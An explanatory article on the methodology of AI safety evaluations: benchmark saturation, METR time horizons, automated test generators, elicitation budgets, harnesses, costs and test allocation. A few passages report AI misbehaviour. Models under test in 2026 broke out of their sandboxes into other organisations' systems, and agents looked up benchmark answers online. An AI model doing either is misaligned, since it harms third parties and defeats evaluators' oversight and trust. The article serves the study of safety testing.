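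Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles from hacking competitions, stayed useful for about as long. When Stanford researchers published it in August 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of the puzzles without hints. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve practically all of them, according to Anthropic's system card. The two results are not quite comparable because Opus 4.6 had 30 attempts at each puzzle, though an attacker can also try more than once.

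By the summer of 2026, leading models were scoring highly on routine cyber tests, according to Axios. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, built its own test because it had no better way to measure its new security models. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, said that if everybody scores 95% on a test, the companies may be training on it. If so, a high score would be a reason to distrust the test, but it wouldn't show that the model is harmless.

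Apollo predicted in 2024 that more capable models would need more tests and more complicated ones. The best-documented case is METR's task set. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own.

### How METR ran out of tasks

METR designed the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) to avoid a fixed ceiling. It paid people with relevant expertise to do software tasks and timed them, over more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. It then had AI models try the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

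To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Later that January, METR revised its task suite and the model's horizon rose to 5 hours and 20 minutes, so the horizon depends somewhat on which tasks are in the suite.

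The curve is reliable only if the suite contains plenty of tasks on both sides of h. The revised suite had 228 tasks, but only five were 16 hours or longer. METR had measured human times for few of the long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Long tasks are hard to time because they require experts willing to spend days on an artificial problem, and some of those experts fail.

The revised suite was close to its limit almost immediately, and it could measure the best models for about four months. In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, and the next month it corrected the central estimate to about 12 hours. In May, it reported only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current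 tasks.

A handful of long tasks does not help much. If a model solves three out of five, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Running the same five tasks again reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts, but it doesn't show how the model would do on other long tasks.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relation was close to what METR had assumed, which is reassuring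 about the recent figures. But the uneven stretch is a reason not to extend the curve confidently past the longest tasks anyone has tried.

METR published a new version of its time horizon task suite in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks that require judgement. Models did worse than humans on one of these open-ended tasks, which involves scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI evaluations, welcomed the change and said that much more work was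 needed.

METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. At that pace, a suite whose longest tasks take 16 hours needs 128-hour tasks to last one more year. Timing three experts takes 48 hours of work for a single 16-hour task and 384 hours, or nearly ten working weeks, for a 128-hour task. METR can avoid this work by estimating how long a task would take, but then the horizon depends partly on people's guesses about work nobody has done. The biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 had the same weakness.

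### Having models build the tests

If tests are slow to build and soon stop being useful, it makes sense to have AI models build them. Anthropic has released two tools for this, both of which test propensity.

Petri, a testing tool from October 2025, starts with a short plain-language instruction, such as to check whether a model will deceive its user when a task goes badly. An "auditor" model then invents a situation, plays the user, and simulates the output of any tools. It adapts its approach during the conversation and can return to an earlier point to try something else. A "judge" model scores the transcript on traits such as deception and sycophancy. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. A team would need a long time to build tests that broad by hand.

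Bloom, a tool from December 2025, builds evaluations for one behaviour at a time. The user describes the behaviour and can add a few examples. One model interprets the description, another writes scenarios meant to elicit the behaviour, a third runs the conversations, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Anthropic used Bloom to evaluate four behaviours in 16 models and said each evaluation took only a few days.

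Anthropic checked Bloom in two ways. People labelled 40 transcripts by hand, and Anthropic compared their scores with those of 11 candidate judge models. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 means that both put the transcripts in the same order. Anthropic also instructed versions of Claude to show ten peculiar habits, and tested whether Bloom could tell them from ordinary Claude. It could in nine cases. In the tenth, a manual check found that ordinary Claude showed the habit about as often.

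This is decent evidence that the tool finds obvious behaviour, but weaker evidence about subtle behaviour. Forty transcripts are too few to establish how often the judge raises false alarms. Agreement was strongest for very high and very low scores, but the reported rate depends on cases near the cutoff of 7. A model following an instruction to behave strangely is also probably easier to catch than one that picked up a bad habit in training.

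Invented situations can also mislead. When Anthropic used Petri to study whether models would report wrongdoing by an employer, they sometimes reported even harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. The models seemed to be responding to the story's narrative pattern. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models had firm views about misconduct, but people found the better explanation by reading the transcripts. A second version of Petri, from January 2026, checks whether the auditor's actions look realistic before the tested model sees them, which should help, although a model does this check too.

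Automation has made it much less work to write many variations on a scenario and hold long conversations with the model being tested. Because the tools can generate new scenarios for each run, leaks into training data matter less, but models are harder to compare if their scenarios differ. A person still has to decide which behaviour would be harmful and label enough transcripts to check the judge. Neither tool removes the need for human baselines, and a simulated tool output can't show whether an exploit would work on a real machine.

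METR's November update included a test of whether models can design new evaluations. METR's own researchers scored the results and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful.

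## What it takes to run evaluations well

The people who run a test of an agent choose many settings, and those choices can move a score by ten or twenty points even when the model and tasks stay the same. Running a test therefore requires care, even though Apollo estimates that it takes about a tenth of the effort.

### What happens during a run

A language model only produces text, so testing it as an agent requires a harness (many papers call it a scaffold), software that gives the model a task, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. In a hacking test, the model might write a command to scan a network. The harness runs the command inside a sandbox and shows the model the result, and the model writes its next command. This continues until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A grader then scores the answer,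 and the harness saves a transcript.

The tester chooses the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts, and whether the model can try again after a wrong answer. These choices largely determine e, the elicitation strength. If a model that could have broken into the network runs out of tokens halfway, the test records a failure.

### How much elicitation changes a score

The best recent evidence on token budgets comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models ten attempts at each task in five public tests. The models could continue well past the usual limits and submit as many answers as they liked. In half of the attempts, the harness told the model whether each answer was right.

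| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

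Extra computing time helped little on the two software tests, partly because evaluators already run them with large budgets. It made almost no difference on HealthBench despite a tiny starting budget, so it does not help on every test. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models.

Small token budgets look most dangerous in evaluations of hacking. All ten models that AISI tested on a set of 71 security puzzles were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect in time horizons, requiring the model to succeed 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's. The best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. A company that had set its threshold at 8 hours would have ruled out the danger with the smaller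 budget but not with the larger one. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with the security company Irregular, also concluded that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do.

Letting a model resubmit answers also raised scores by between 6 and 17 points in McFadyen and colleagues' tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 when it did not. Whether a safety test should give this feedback depends on the threat. Feedback is realistic in a hacking test because a hacker finds out almost immediately whether an exploit works, but somebody trying to grow a pathogen may wait much longer and get a less clear answer.

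The harness can matter as much as the budget. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three harnesses on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. One harness was a simple loop in which the model alternated between thinking and acting. Another gave the model separate roles as planner, actor and reviewer, and the third made it write a full plan first. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best harness than with its worst. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 6 points.

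The 28-point gap calls for some caution because it leaves out runs that a software defect spoiled. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simple loop, which did worst for Opus, also had a different web tool from the other two harnesses, so some of the difference may come from the tool. Among the Claude models on the harder tasks, the strongest gained the most from the more elaborate harnesses. This contradicts Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness, which would have made testing easier.

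Finding a good harness takes skilled work. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its original time-horizon study, and did less for the others. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that elicitation mattered much more than the model's version on certain agent tasks.

Harnesses may matter less for propensity tests. Starace reports that *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a large study of six models, found that harnesses had only small effects on measured safety when the question format stayed the same. Someone running a propensity test might therefore do better to compare multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions than to spend weeks on the harness.

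More reasoning can also fail to improve a model's score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared lower and higher settings for how long a model reasons before it acts, and the higher setting gave an equal or lower score in 21 of 36 comparisons. The models it tested are now old, but testers still have to try several configurations, because the most expensive one may not be the strongest.

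Under one company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the resources used for elicitation in testing should reflect those available to the attackers the company fears. This is a sensible rule, but it requires the company to say how much money and skill those attackers have. McFadyen and colleagues add that tests with low budgets are also informative, because they show what somebody with few resources could do. AISI is working on a more practical stopping rule, the "minimum informative budget", which is the point at which extra computing time no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. If the model's score is still rising when the tester stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

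### One success or eight

An agent that completes a task once may fail the same task on another run. The best-known example comes from τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article by the EvalEval Coalition, a group that studies evaluation practice, reports that performance on τ-bench can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed on all eight runs.

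The two numbers also show that the agent does some tasks reliably and others only occasionally. If it had an independent 60% chance on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row only 1.7% of the time (0.6 to the eighth power), not 25%.

An airline choosing a customer-service agent should look at the 25%, the share of tasks that the agent completes in all eight attempts. An evaluator worried about cyberattacks usually needs the share that the agent completes at least once in eight attempts, because an attacker can often try again. If every attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, that share would be 99.9%. The true figure must be lower if the agent can never do some of the tasks, but it could still be far above 60%. Evaluators have to run each task more than once to measure either share.

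Tokens used to repeat a test can't also be used for elicitation, such as giving the model longer runs. In its tests of long cyberattacks, AISI gave Claude Opus 4.5 an average of 15 runs with up to 10 million tokens and 5 runs with up to 100 million. The short runs show how consistent the model is on the early steps, and the long ones show how far it can get. AISI still expected more computing time to improve the results.

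### What it costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is the best public record of running costs. Kapoor and colleagues paid about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks (public test sets), an average of less than two dollars each. Some tests cost far more. One pass through GAIA with an expensive combination of model and harness cost $2,829, and the researchers left Claude Opus 4.1 out of a web-browsing test because they expected including it to cost about $20,000.

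Running each combination once on each task cost $40,000. The EvalEval Coalition calculates that running each one eight times would cost about $320,000.

Tests with long tasks cost more. PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and one evaluation costs about $9,500. About $8,000 of that is for running the agent, and $1,320 is for another model to grade the work. These figures are based on OpenAI's o1, which is two years old, so a current model could cost much more or much less.

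The cost of running an evaluation still varies widely between models. At October 2026 prices, one pass through 555 tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, cost $4.77 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $191 with Claude Opus 5. Luna completed 448 tasks and Opus 459. These costs leave out the simulator and the grader.

Most safety tests of hacking are closer in cost to PaperBench than to tests of office work. If AISI's 71 puzzles each got five attempts, and every attempt used its full 50 million tokens, the total would be 17.75 billion tokens. That would cost about $22,000 at GPT-5's 2025 input price of $1.25 per million tokens, and about $266,000 at Claude Opus 4.1's price of $15. Real runs often stop early and repeated text is discounted, which lowers the cost, but output tokens cost more than input tokens.

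A company that spends $50 million to $100 million training a model can afford to run any of these tests, but most university groups and many outside evaluators can't. Inside the companies, skilled staff and time before release are probably scarcer than money for testing.

### Running fewer tasks

If evaluations are expensive to run, companies can save money by running fewer tasks. This works well for fixed sets of questions. The EvalEval Coalition describes research on HELM, a large collection of language tests from Stanford, in which using 100 to 200 times less computing left the ranking of models nearly unchanged. Other researchers reduced a set of 14,000 exam questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. Such large reductions are possible because a small number of the thousands of questions in these sets account for most of the differences between models.

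Agent tests have fewer tasks to cut. They usually contain dozens or hundreds, and each task is a long run whose result depends on luck and on the harness. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found that evaluators can shorten these tests simply by keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. If a share p of agents pass a task, the information it gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p). This is highest when p is 50% and about a fifth as high when p is 95%, because a task that nearly every agent passes hardly separates one from another.

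This filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes the test about 1.8 to 3.3 times shorter. The EvalEval Coalition puts the saving slightly higher, at 2 to 3.5 times. In Ndzomga's hardest check, which used agents with an unfamiliar harness, the short test still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

The short test was much worse at predicting agents' full scores than at ranking the agents. It accounted for 90% of the variation in full scores in the easiest check, but only 65% with an unfamiliar harness. Ndzomga reasonably accepts this weakness because people who read leaderboards mostly want to know which agent is better.

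A safety decision needs a shortened test to do more than rank models correctly. Suppose a company's threshold is 50%, and a shortened test scores two models at 40% and 30% when the full test would have scored them at 65% and 55%. The ranking is correct, but the company would wrongly conclude that both models fall below the threshold.

The filter also discards the tasks that matter most for ruling out a dangerous ability. In the earlier example of software developers attacking their employer's network, the threshold was a 10% success rate. A task that few earlier agents could do would fall below the 30% limit and be dropped. A company that wants to rule out such an ability should cut the easy tasks first and keep the hard ones, even if no model has solved them yet. Ndzomga recommends full runs when a benchmark is new, when models become much more capable, and from time to time to check for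 drift.

Adding tasks has limits as well. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a formula for how reliably a test ranks the underlying models:

R = M / (M + T/n + H/h + E/(n × h))

Here M is how much the models really differ, T is how much their relative performance changes from task to task, and H is how much it changes from harness to harness. E is the remaining noise, n is the number of tasks and h is the number of harnesses. As n grows, T/n and E/(n × h) shrink towards zero, but H/h does not change. If H is as large as M and the tester uses two harnesses, R cannot exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, however many tasks there are.

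When Hardy and colleagues fitted the formula to data from the leaderboard, they estimated that adding even infinitely many similar tasks to any one benchmark would raise R by at most about 0.10. They projected that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise it from 0.44 to 0.75. Rankings of complete systems (a model with a particular harness) were already very reliable, at 0.94 or higher.

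A company can therefore be fairly confident about how its product compares with another, but much less confident about the underlying model. The risk of misuse often depends on the model, because an attacker with access to it can write a new harness. The attacker will also use the best harness available, so evaluators should report the highest score they found as well as the average.

### Reading the transcripts

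A score doesn't show why the model failed. Kapoor and colleagues examined transcripts of 1,634 runs from three benchmarks using Docent, a tool in which a language model searches for behaviour the user describes. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks, the agent had hit at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, but a missing file can hide an ability the model has, just as a faulty check in SWE-bench Verified can.

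Other errors inflated scores. In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the work. One harness for the airline tasks in τ-bench included examples taken from the test itself, which the researchers discovered only after paying for the runs. The EvalEval Coalition adds that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of those tasks in their original version.

People could not read all these transcripts in the weeks before a release, so automated review is probably the only way to cover them. Kapoor and colleagues hand-checked a sample of the runs that Docent flagged. That shows how often Docent's flags were right but little about what it missed, so someone should also read a few transcripts that it passed as normal.

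### Comparing one model with the next

Companies often justify a release by comparing the new model with one they have already released. The comparison is fair only if both models get the same tasks, tools and budget, which can be hard to ensure. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers switched to a different model under the same name without announcing it. One change to OpenAI's interface broke several harnesses.

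Comparing models at the same budget can still be misleading if that budget is small. AISI found that newer models make better use of extra computing time, so the gap between generations widens as the budget grows. For models released over the past year, the trend in hacking horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A company that compares two models only at the low budget may conclude that the new one is barely more dangerous. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations across a wide range of budgets, which means rerunning the old model.

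### What shared tools save

Every evaluator needs a harness, a sandbox, a grader and a log, and for years many evaluators wrote their own. AISI's Inspect is a free framework that provides these parts. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, encouraged grant applicants to build their tests with it. In Starace's study, Inspect let one independent researcher complete 5,907 runs with models from three companies, using a ready-made scorer, basic harness and version of GAIA. Starace still had to patch the software before Google's model could combine web search with other tools.

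Kapoor and colleagues give the clearest figures for engineering time. Setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, and their shared harness reduced this to hours. Spreading runs over hundreds of rented machines also cut the running time from weeks to hours. These are estimates by the people who built the software, which was itself a large project. But the software saves time with every new benchmark and every new model, so a company that releases several models a year should quickly recover the effort of building it.

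Sharing evaluation results could also save money. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) introduced a common format for these results in *Every Eval Ever*, with software that converts logs from Inspect and two other frameworks. Their public database covers more than 22,000 models, and they estimate that reproducing the results in it would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing alone.

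The format also helps people work out why two results disagree. LLaMA 65B, an older model, scored 63.7 on a well-known exam in one published result and 48.8 in another because the testers used different harnesses. Results often omit such details. Across the 31 formats in Batzner and colleagues' database, an average of only 23% of results included the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

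The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the database, argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening tests combined. That seems optimistic for agent tests, since using a result twice halves the cost and Ndzomga's filter alone saves about as much. A company testing an unreleased model also has no earlier results for that model, though it can reuse the old model's transcripts for comparison if someone recorded the settings.

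### Short windows, limited access and secure environments

Outside testers face tighter limits than a company's own staff. In July 2026, some told Axios that they were getting days to study a model before release, down from weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the company limits how fast they can use it.

Suppose the connection allows 2 million tokens a minute. Five days of continuous use would then provide 14.4 billion tokens, less than the 17.75 billion that five full-budget attempts at AISI's puzzles could require. The tester would have to reduce the token budget, the number of attempts or the number of tasks, and any of these makes it easier to miss a dangerous ability. If the purpose is to rule out such an ability, the least harmful cut is probably to drop the easy puzzles and give the hard ones their full budget.

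Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these problems come from the testers' dependence on the companies. Access is voluntary, so testers have to stay on good terms with the firms they are assessing and can't easily insist on another week of testing.

Security risks have made tests even harder to run. Several times in 2026, models under test reached systems outside their test environments, and in some cases they broke into other organisations. An evaluator who gives a model hacking tools, a large budget and a reason to succeed now has to treat the test itself as a possible source of harm. The evaluator has to seal the sandbox, limit network access, watch runs as they happen and have a way to stop them.

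These precautions can weaken the test. A model without internet access can't look up a software manual or download a tool, as a real attacker would, and copying such material into the sandbox takes time. Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that tighter security would also make it harder for outsiders to access models.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that outside testing should begin during training, because a badly behaved model could already do damage in training or internal tests. Starting earlier would also give testers more than a few days. But they would be working with a model whose abilities nobody has measured, so the company would have to secure the test environment before knowing how strong the security needed to be. Chan supports earlier testing and tighter sandboxes, but doubts that anyone can reliably contain a model much smarter than the people who built the sandbox.

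## How to divide effort between building and running

A company that tests for one kind of harm can spend its next month building new tests, to raise coverage (c), or running its existing tests more thoroughly, to raise elicitation strength (e). The better choice depends on how high c and e already are and how much effort it takes to raise each.

### A rule for the next unit of effort

The table applies the simple formula for detection probability, d = c × e, to two invented test suites.

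| Suite | c | e | d | Gain in d if c rises by 0.1 | Gain in d if e rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few tests, run well | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Many tests, run poorly | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

If the first company builds enough tests to raise c from 0.4 to 0.5, d rises from 0.36 to 0.45. Perfect elicitation would raise d only to 0.40. The second company gains three times as much from better runs as from new tests.

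The gain from extra coverage is e times the increase in c, because a new test only helps if somebody runs it well enough to reveal something. The gain from better elicitation is c times the increase in e, because a better harness doesn't help with dangers that no test covers. If equal increases in c and e take the same effort, the company should work on whichever is lower.

Equal increases in c and e rarely take the same effort, so the company should compare how much each raises d per unit of effort. Suppose the first company needs three months to raise c by 0.1 and one month to raise e by 0.1. Building then adds 0.03 to d per month and running adds 0.04, so running is slightly better even though coverage is the weak point. In general, if k_c and k_e are the amounts of effort needed for equal increases in c and e, building is better when e/k_c is larger than c/k_e. These amounts also change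 as c and e rise. Raising e from 0.9 to 1.0 would mean never missing anything that a test addresses, which probably takes much longer than a month, if it is possible at all.

A new model can shift the priority from running tests back to building them. Suppose the second company improves its runs until e is 0.8, which brings d to 0.72. It then trains a stronger model that saturates many of the tests, so c falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and d falls to 0.32, although the staff run the tests as carefully as before. Another 0.1 of coverage now adds 0.08 to d, while another 0.1 of elicitation adds only 0.04, so the company should go back to building tests.

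This rule is hard to apply mainly because nobody observes c or e. A clean result could mean that the model is harmless, that no test addressed the danger, or that the testers gave up too early. A company can roughly estimate e by planting a known behaviour in a model and checking whether the tests reveal it, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude peculiar habits to try out Bloom. Estimating c is harder because nobody can list the dangers they haven't thought of. The formula also treats every danger as equally easy to reveal. If the testers' runs are weakest on the hardest tasks, and those tasks address the worst dangers, an average e of 0.9 is misleading.

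Harms also differ in severity, so a 0.04 gain in detecting help with a pandemic weapon may be worth more than a 0.09 gain in detecting help with fraud. Comparing these gains requires the same uncertain estimates of probability and damage as choosing which harms to measure.

### A model with levels of danger

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, partly account for severity. They order tests by the danger each can reveal, on a single scale y that runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. Evaluators can't directly observe an AI system's true danger level, y_t. They see only ŷ, the highest level at which any test reveals a danger.

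How close ŷ gets to y_t depends on the test sensitivity r(y), which is a rate. If the tests have revealed nothing higher on the scale, the chance that they reveal a danger in a narrow band of width dy around y is r(y) × dy. Tests for dangers above y_t always come back negative because the system cannot do anything that dangerous.

To find the chance that the tests reveal nothing above some level x, divide the range between x and y_t into many narrow bands and multiply together the chances of seeing nothing in each. As the bands get narrower, the product becomes

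P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y_t.

The integral is the area under the sensitivity curve between x and the true level. An area of 1 leaves a 37% chance of seeing nothing in that range, and an area of 2 leaves 14%.

Bova and colleagues use the formula to calculate three measures of failure. The first is bias, the average difference between ŷ and y_t. With a constant sensitivity k, the evaluators' underestimate soon settles at about 1/k, which is half a level when k is 2 and two levels when k is 0.5. The other two are the chance that evaluators completely miss the crossing of a danger threshold and the expected lag before they notice it, counting only the cases in which they do.

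In the main example, the threshold is 5 and danger rises by one level per time step until it reaches 10. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the results that Bova and colleagues report for a strong suite and a weak one. The strong suite has an expected lag of 0.5 steps and practically no chance of a miss. The weak suite has an expected lag of about 1.5 steps and an 8% chance of a miss, or exp(−0.5 × 5). This is a good result for a suite with a quarter of the strong suite's sensitivity, but it depends on the weak suite being equally sensitive at every level.

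Suppose the evaluators lacked the resources to build proper tests for dangers above level 6, and sensitivity there is only 0.1. For the strong suite, the area above the threshold is 2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4, and the chance of a miss is exp(−2.4), or 9%. For the weak suite, the area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss is 41%. The weak suite's expected lag falls to 1.27 steps, but only because the evaluators now never notice many crossings that they would have noticed late.

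If the threshold were 8 instead of 5, both suites would miss the crossing 82% of the time, and the good testing below level 6 would not help detect it.

### Where extra testing does the most good

The same formula shows what the evaluators with the weak suite could gain from one more unit of testing. A unit is an extra 1 of sensitivity across one level, or an extra 0.2 across five levels.

| Where the extra unit goes | Chance of missing the crossing | Expected lag, if noticed |
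|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 41% | 1.27 |
| Levels 4 to 5, below the threshold | 41% | 1.27 |
| Levels 5 to 6, just past the threshold | 15% | 0.59 |
| Spread over levels 5 to 10 | 15% | 1.33 |
| Levels 9 to 10 | 15% | 2.21 |

The extra unit raises the area from 0.9 to 1.9 and cuts the chance of a miss to 15% wherever evaluators place it above the threshold. Placing it just past the threshold also lets them learn of the crossing much sooner, whereas extra tests at the top of the scale mostly reveal the danger after the system has been past the threshold for four or five steps.

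Bova and colleagues assume that a unit of sensitivity takes about the same resources at every level. If tests for worse dangers cost more to build, as the price of unpublished software flaws suggests, the case for testing just past the threshold is even stronger.

But a company should not neglect the levels below it. In simulations of a test suite that grows over time, Bova and colleagues found that evaluators underestimate danger by a growing amount if they spend limited resources only on dangers close to what current systems can do. The evaluators choose each new test using their last estimate, which was already too low, so they aim the next tests too low as well.

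If companies focus only on a distant threshold, they miss the trend. They may see little sign of danger for years, cut the testing budget, and then find that a system has passed the threshold before anyone has prepared a response. They may also have set the threshold too high, in which case harm could occur while every test for the threshold comes back negative.

Bova and colleagues advise evaluators to divide each period's budget between tests near the estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also warn against delay, because a company that starts late has less time to reach the same sensitivity. It also has less information about how fast danger is rising, so it is more likely to put the tests in the wrong place. When danger is rising slowly and no threshold is near, they suggest building new tests at or near the threshold. Evaluators should write down in advance which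 results would confirm the current estimate and which would show it is too low, then move resources accordingly.

In another simulation, competition between companies makes investment in tests fall quickly after a good start. The early tests keep the underestimates small for a while, but the estimates suddenly become much worse just past the threshold. A long run of accurate results could therefore make a company confident shortly before its estimates become much less accurate.

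The model assumes no false alarms and puts every danger on one scale, although a system that can both plan over long periods and deceive its overseers may be more dangerous than either ability suggests alone. Bova and colleagues discussed applying the model to real evaluations by Apollo and METR, but concluded that inferring r(y) from the published results was too difficult for now.

For a company choosing between building and running tests, the model's biggest omission is that r(y) does not separate the two. Sensitivity at a given level of danger could be low because there are no tests there or because the testers run them badly. In the simulations, test results also persist from one system to the next, so evaluators learn nothing by repeating an old test. AISI's experiments with token budgets show that evaluators can learn from repeating a test in practice. The model is therefore more useful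 for choosing the level of danger at which to add effort than for choosing between building and running.

### The case for building more tests

Because companies can't look up the values of c, e or r(y), people argue about allocation mostly from experience. In 2024 Apollo Research argued that coverage was the weak point. Its staff had the impression from conversations that people at AI companies, government institutes and universities agreed, but they had not done a survey.

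Apollo's best argument is that companies and governments make high-stakes decisions with whatever tests they have and won't wait for better ones. Work on a test that takes months to build therefore has to start before anyone knows exactly which model will need it. Apollo thought paying only for test runs would not produce the missing tests, so it asked for funding for outside test builders, technical staff in government institutes and larger evaluation teams within AI companies.

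One reply is that new tests do not necessarily raise coverage. In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) worried that much work on safety evaluations followed the reasoning that something must be done, and this is something. He judged proposals by four criteria, the first being whether what they tested could be measured with scientific rigour, and often saw proposals that failed all four. He doubted that tests of a model on its own could predict its effect on science or the economy, because that effect depends heavily on the society around it. A company could build fifty such tests without raising c.

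Another reply comes from Apollo itself, which had no principled way to measure how hard evaluators had tried to bring out an ability. It compared the problem to jailbreaking. Developers test extensively for jailbreaks before release, yet users still find one within hours or days. New tests can also miss abilities if the company runs them as badly as the old ones. If e is 0.3, even complete coverage gives a detection probability of only 0.3.

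Apollo also found it hard to turn its results for OpenAI's o1-preview into concrete recommendations, partly because there were no clear thresholds to compare them with. A company in that position would do better to set thresholds before running more tests, because without them nobody would know how to use the extra results.

The argument for building new tests is strongest when a company has hardly any for a particular harm, or when a new model has saturated the old ones. It is weaker when the company has a large suite but has never run the hard parts with a substantial budget.

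### The case for running existing tests more thoroughly

Repetition alone can raise e a lot. Suppose a model can do a dangerous task but succeeds in only 30% of attempts. A tester who tries once has an e of 0.3. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If c is 0.9, d rises from 0.27 to 0.75 without any building. Five more attempts raise d to 0.87, a much smaller gain for the same money. Repetition only corrects for bad luck, however. If the sandbox lacks a tool the model needs, the model will fail all ten times.

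In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) show how much a single run misses. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the assistant tasks in GAIA and the customer-service tasks in τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction five ways, changed the format of the tools and data, and made tools fail with 20% probability.

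To measure consistency, they calculated (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs in which the model succeeded, and averaged the results over all tasks. A model that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, and a model that succeeds half the time scores 0. All the models had low consistency. Across 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to attempt a task.

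The models handled tool failures well, but many were sensitive to a simple rewording of the instructions. If a model fails a test of dangerous ability under one wording but would succeed under another, an evaluator who tries only the first will underestimate the model's ability, whereas an attacker can keep rewording the task.

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out attacks and used one harness for each test, so their figures do not show how often a safety evaluation goes wrong. But safety evaluations have the same sources of variation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that decisions about deploying an agent can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the running time and the judge. It also notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, which is a reason to examine the whole run as well as its outcome.

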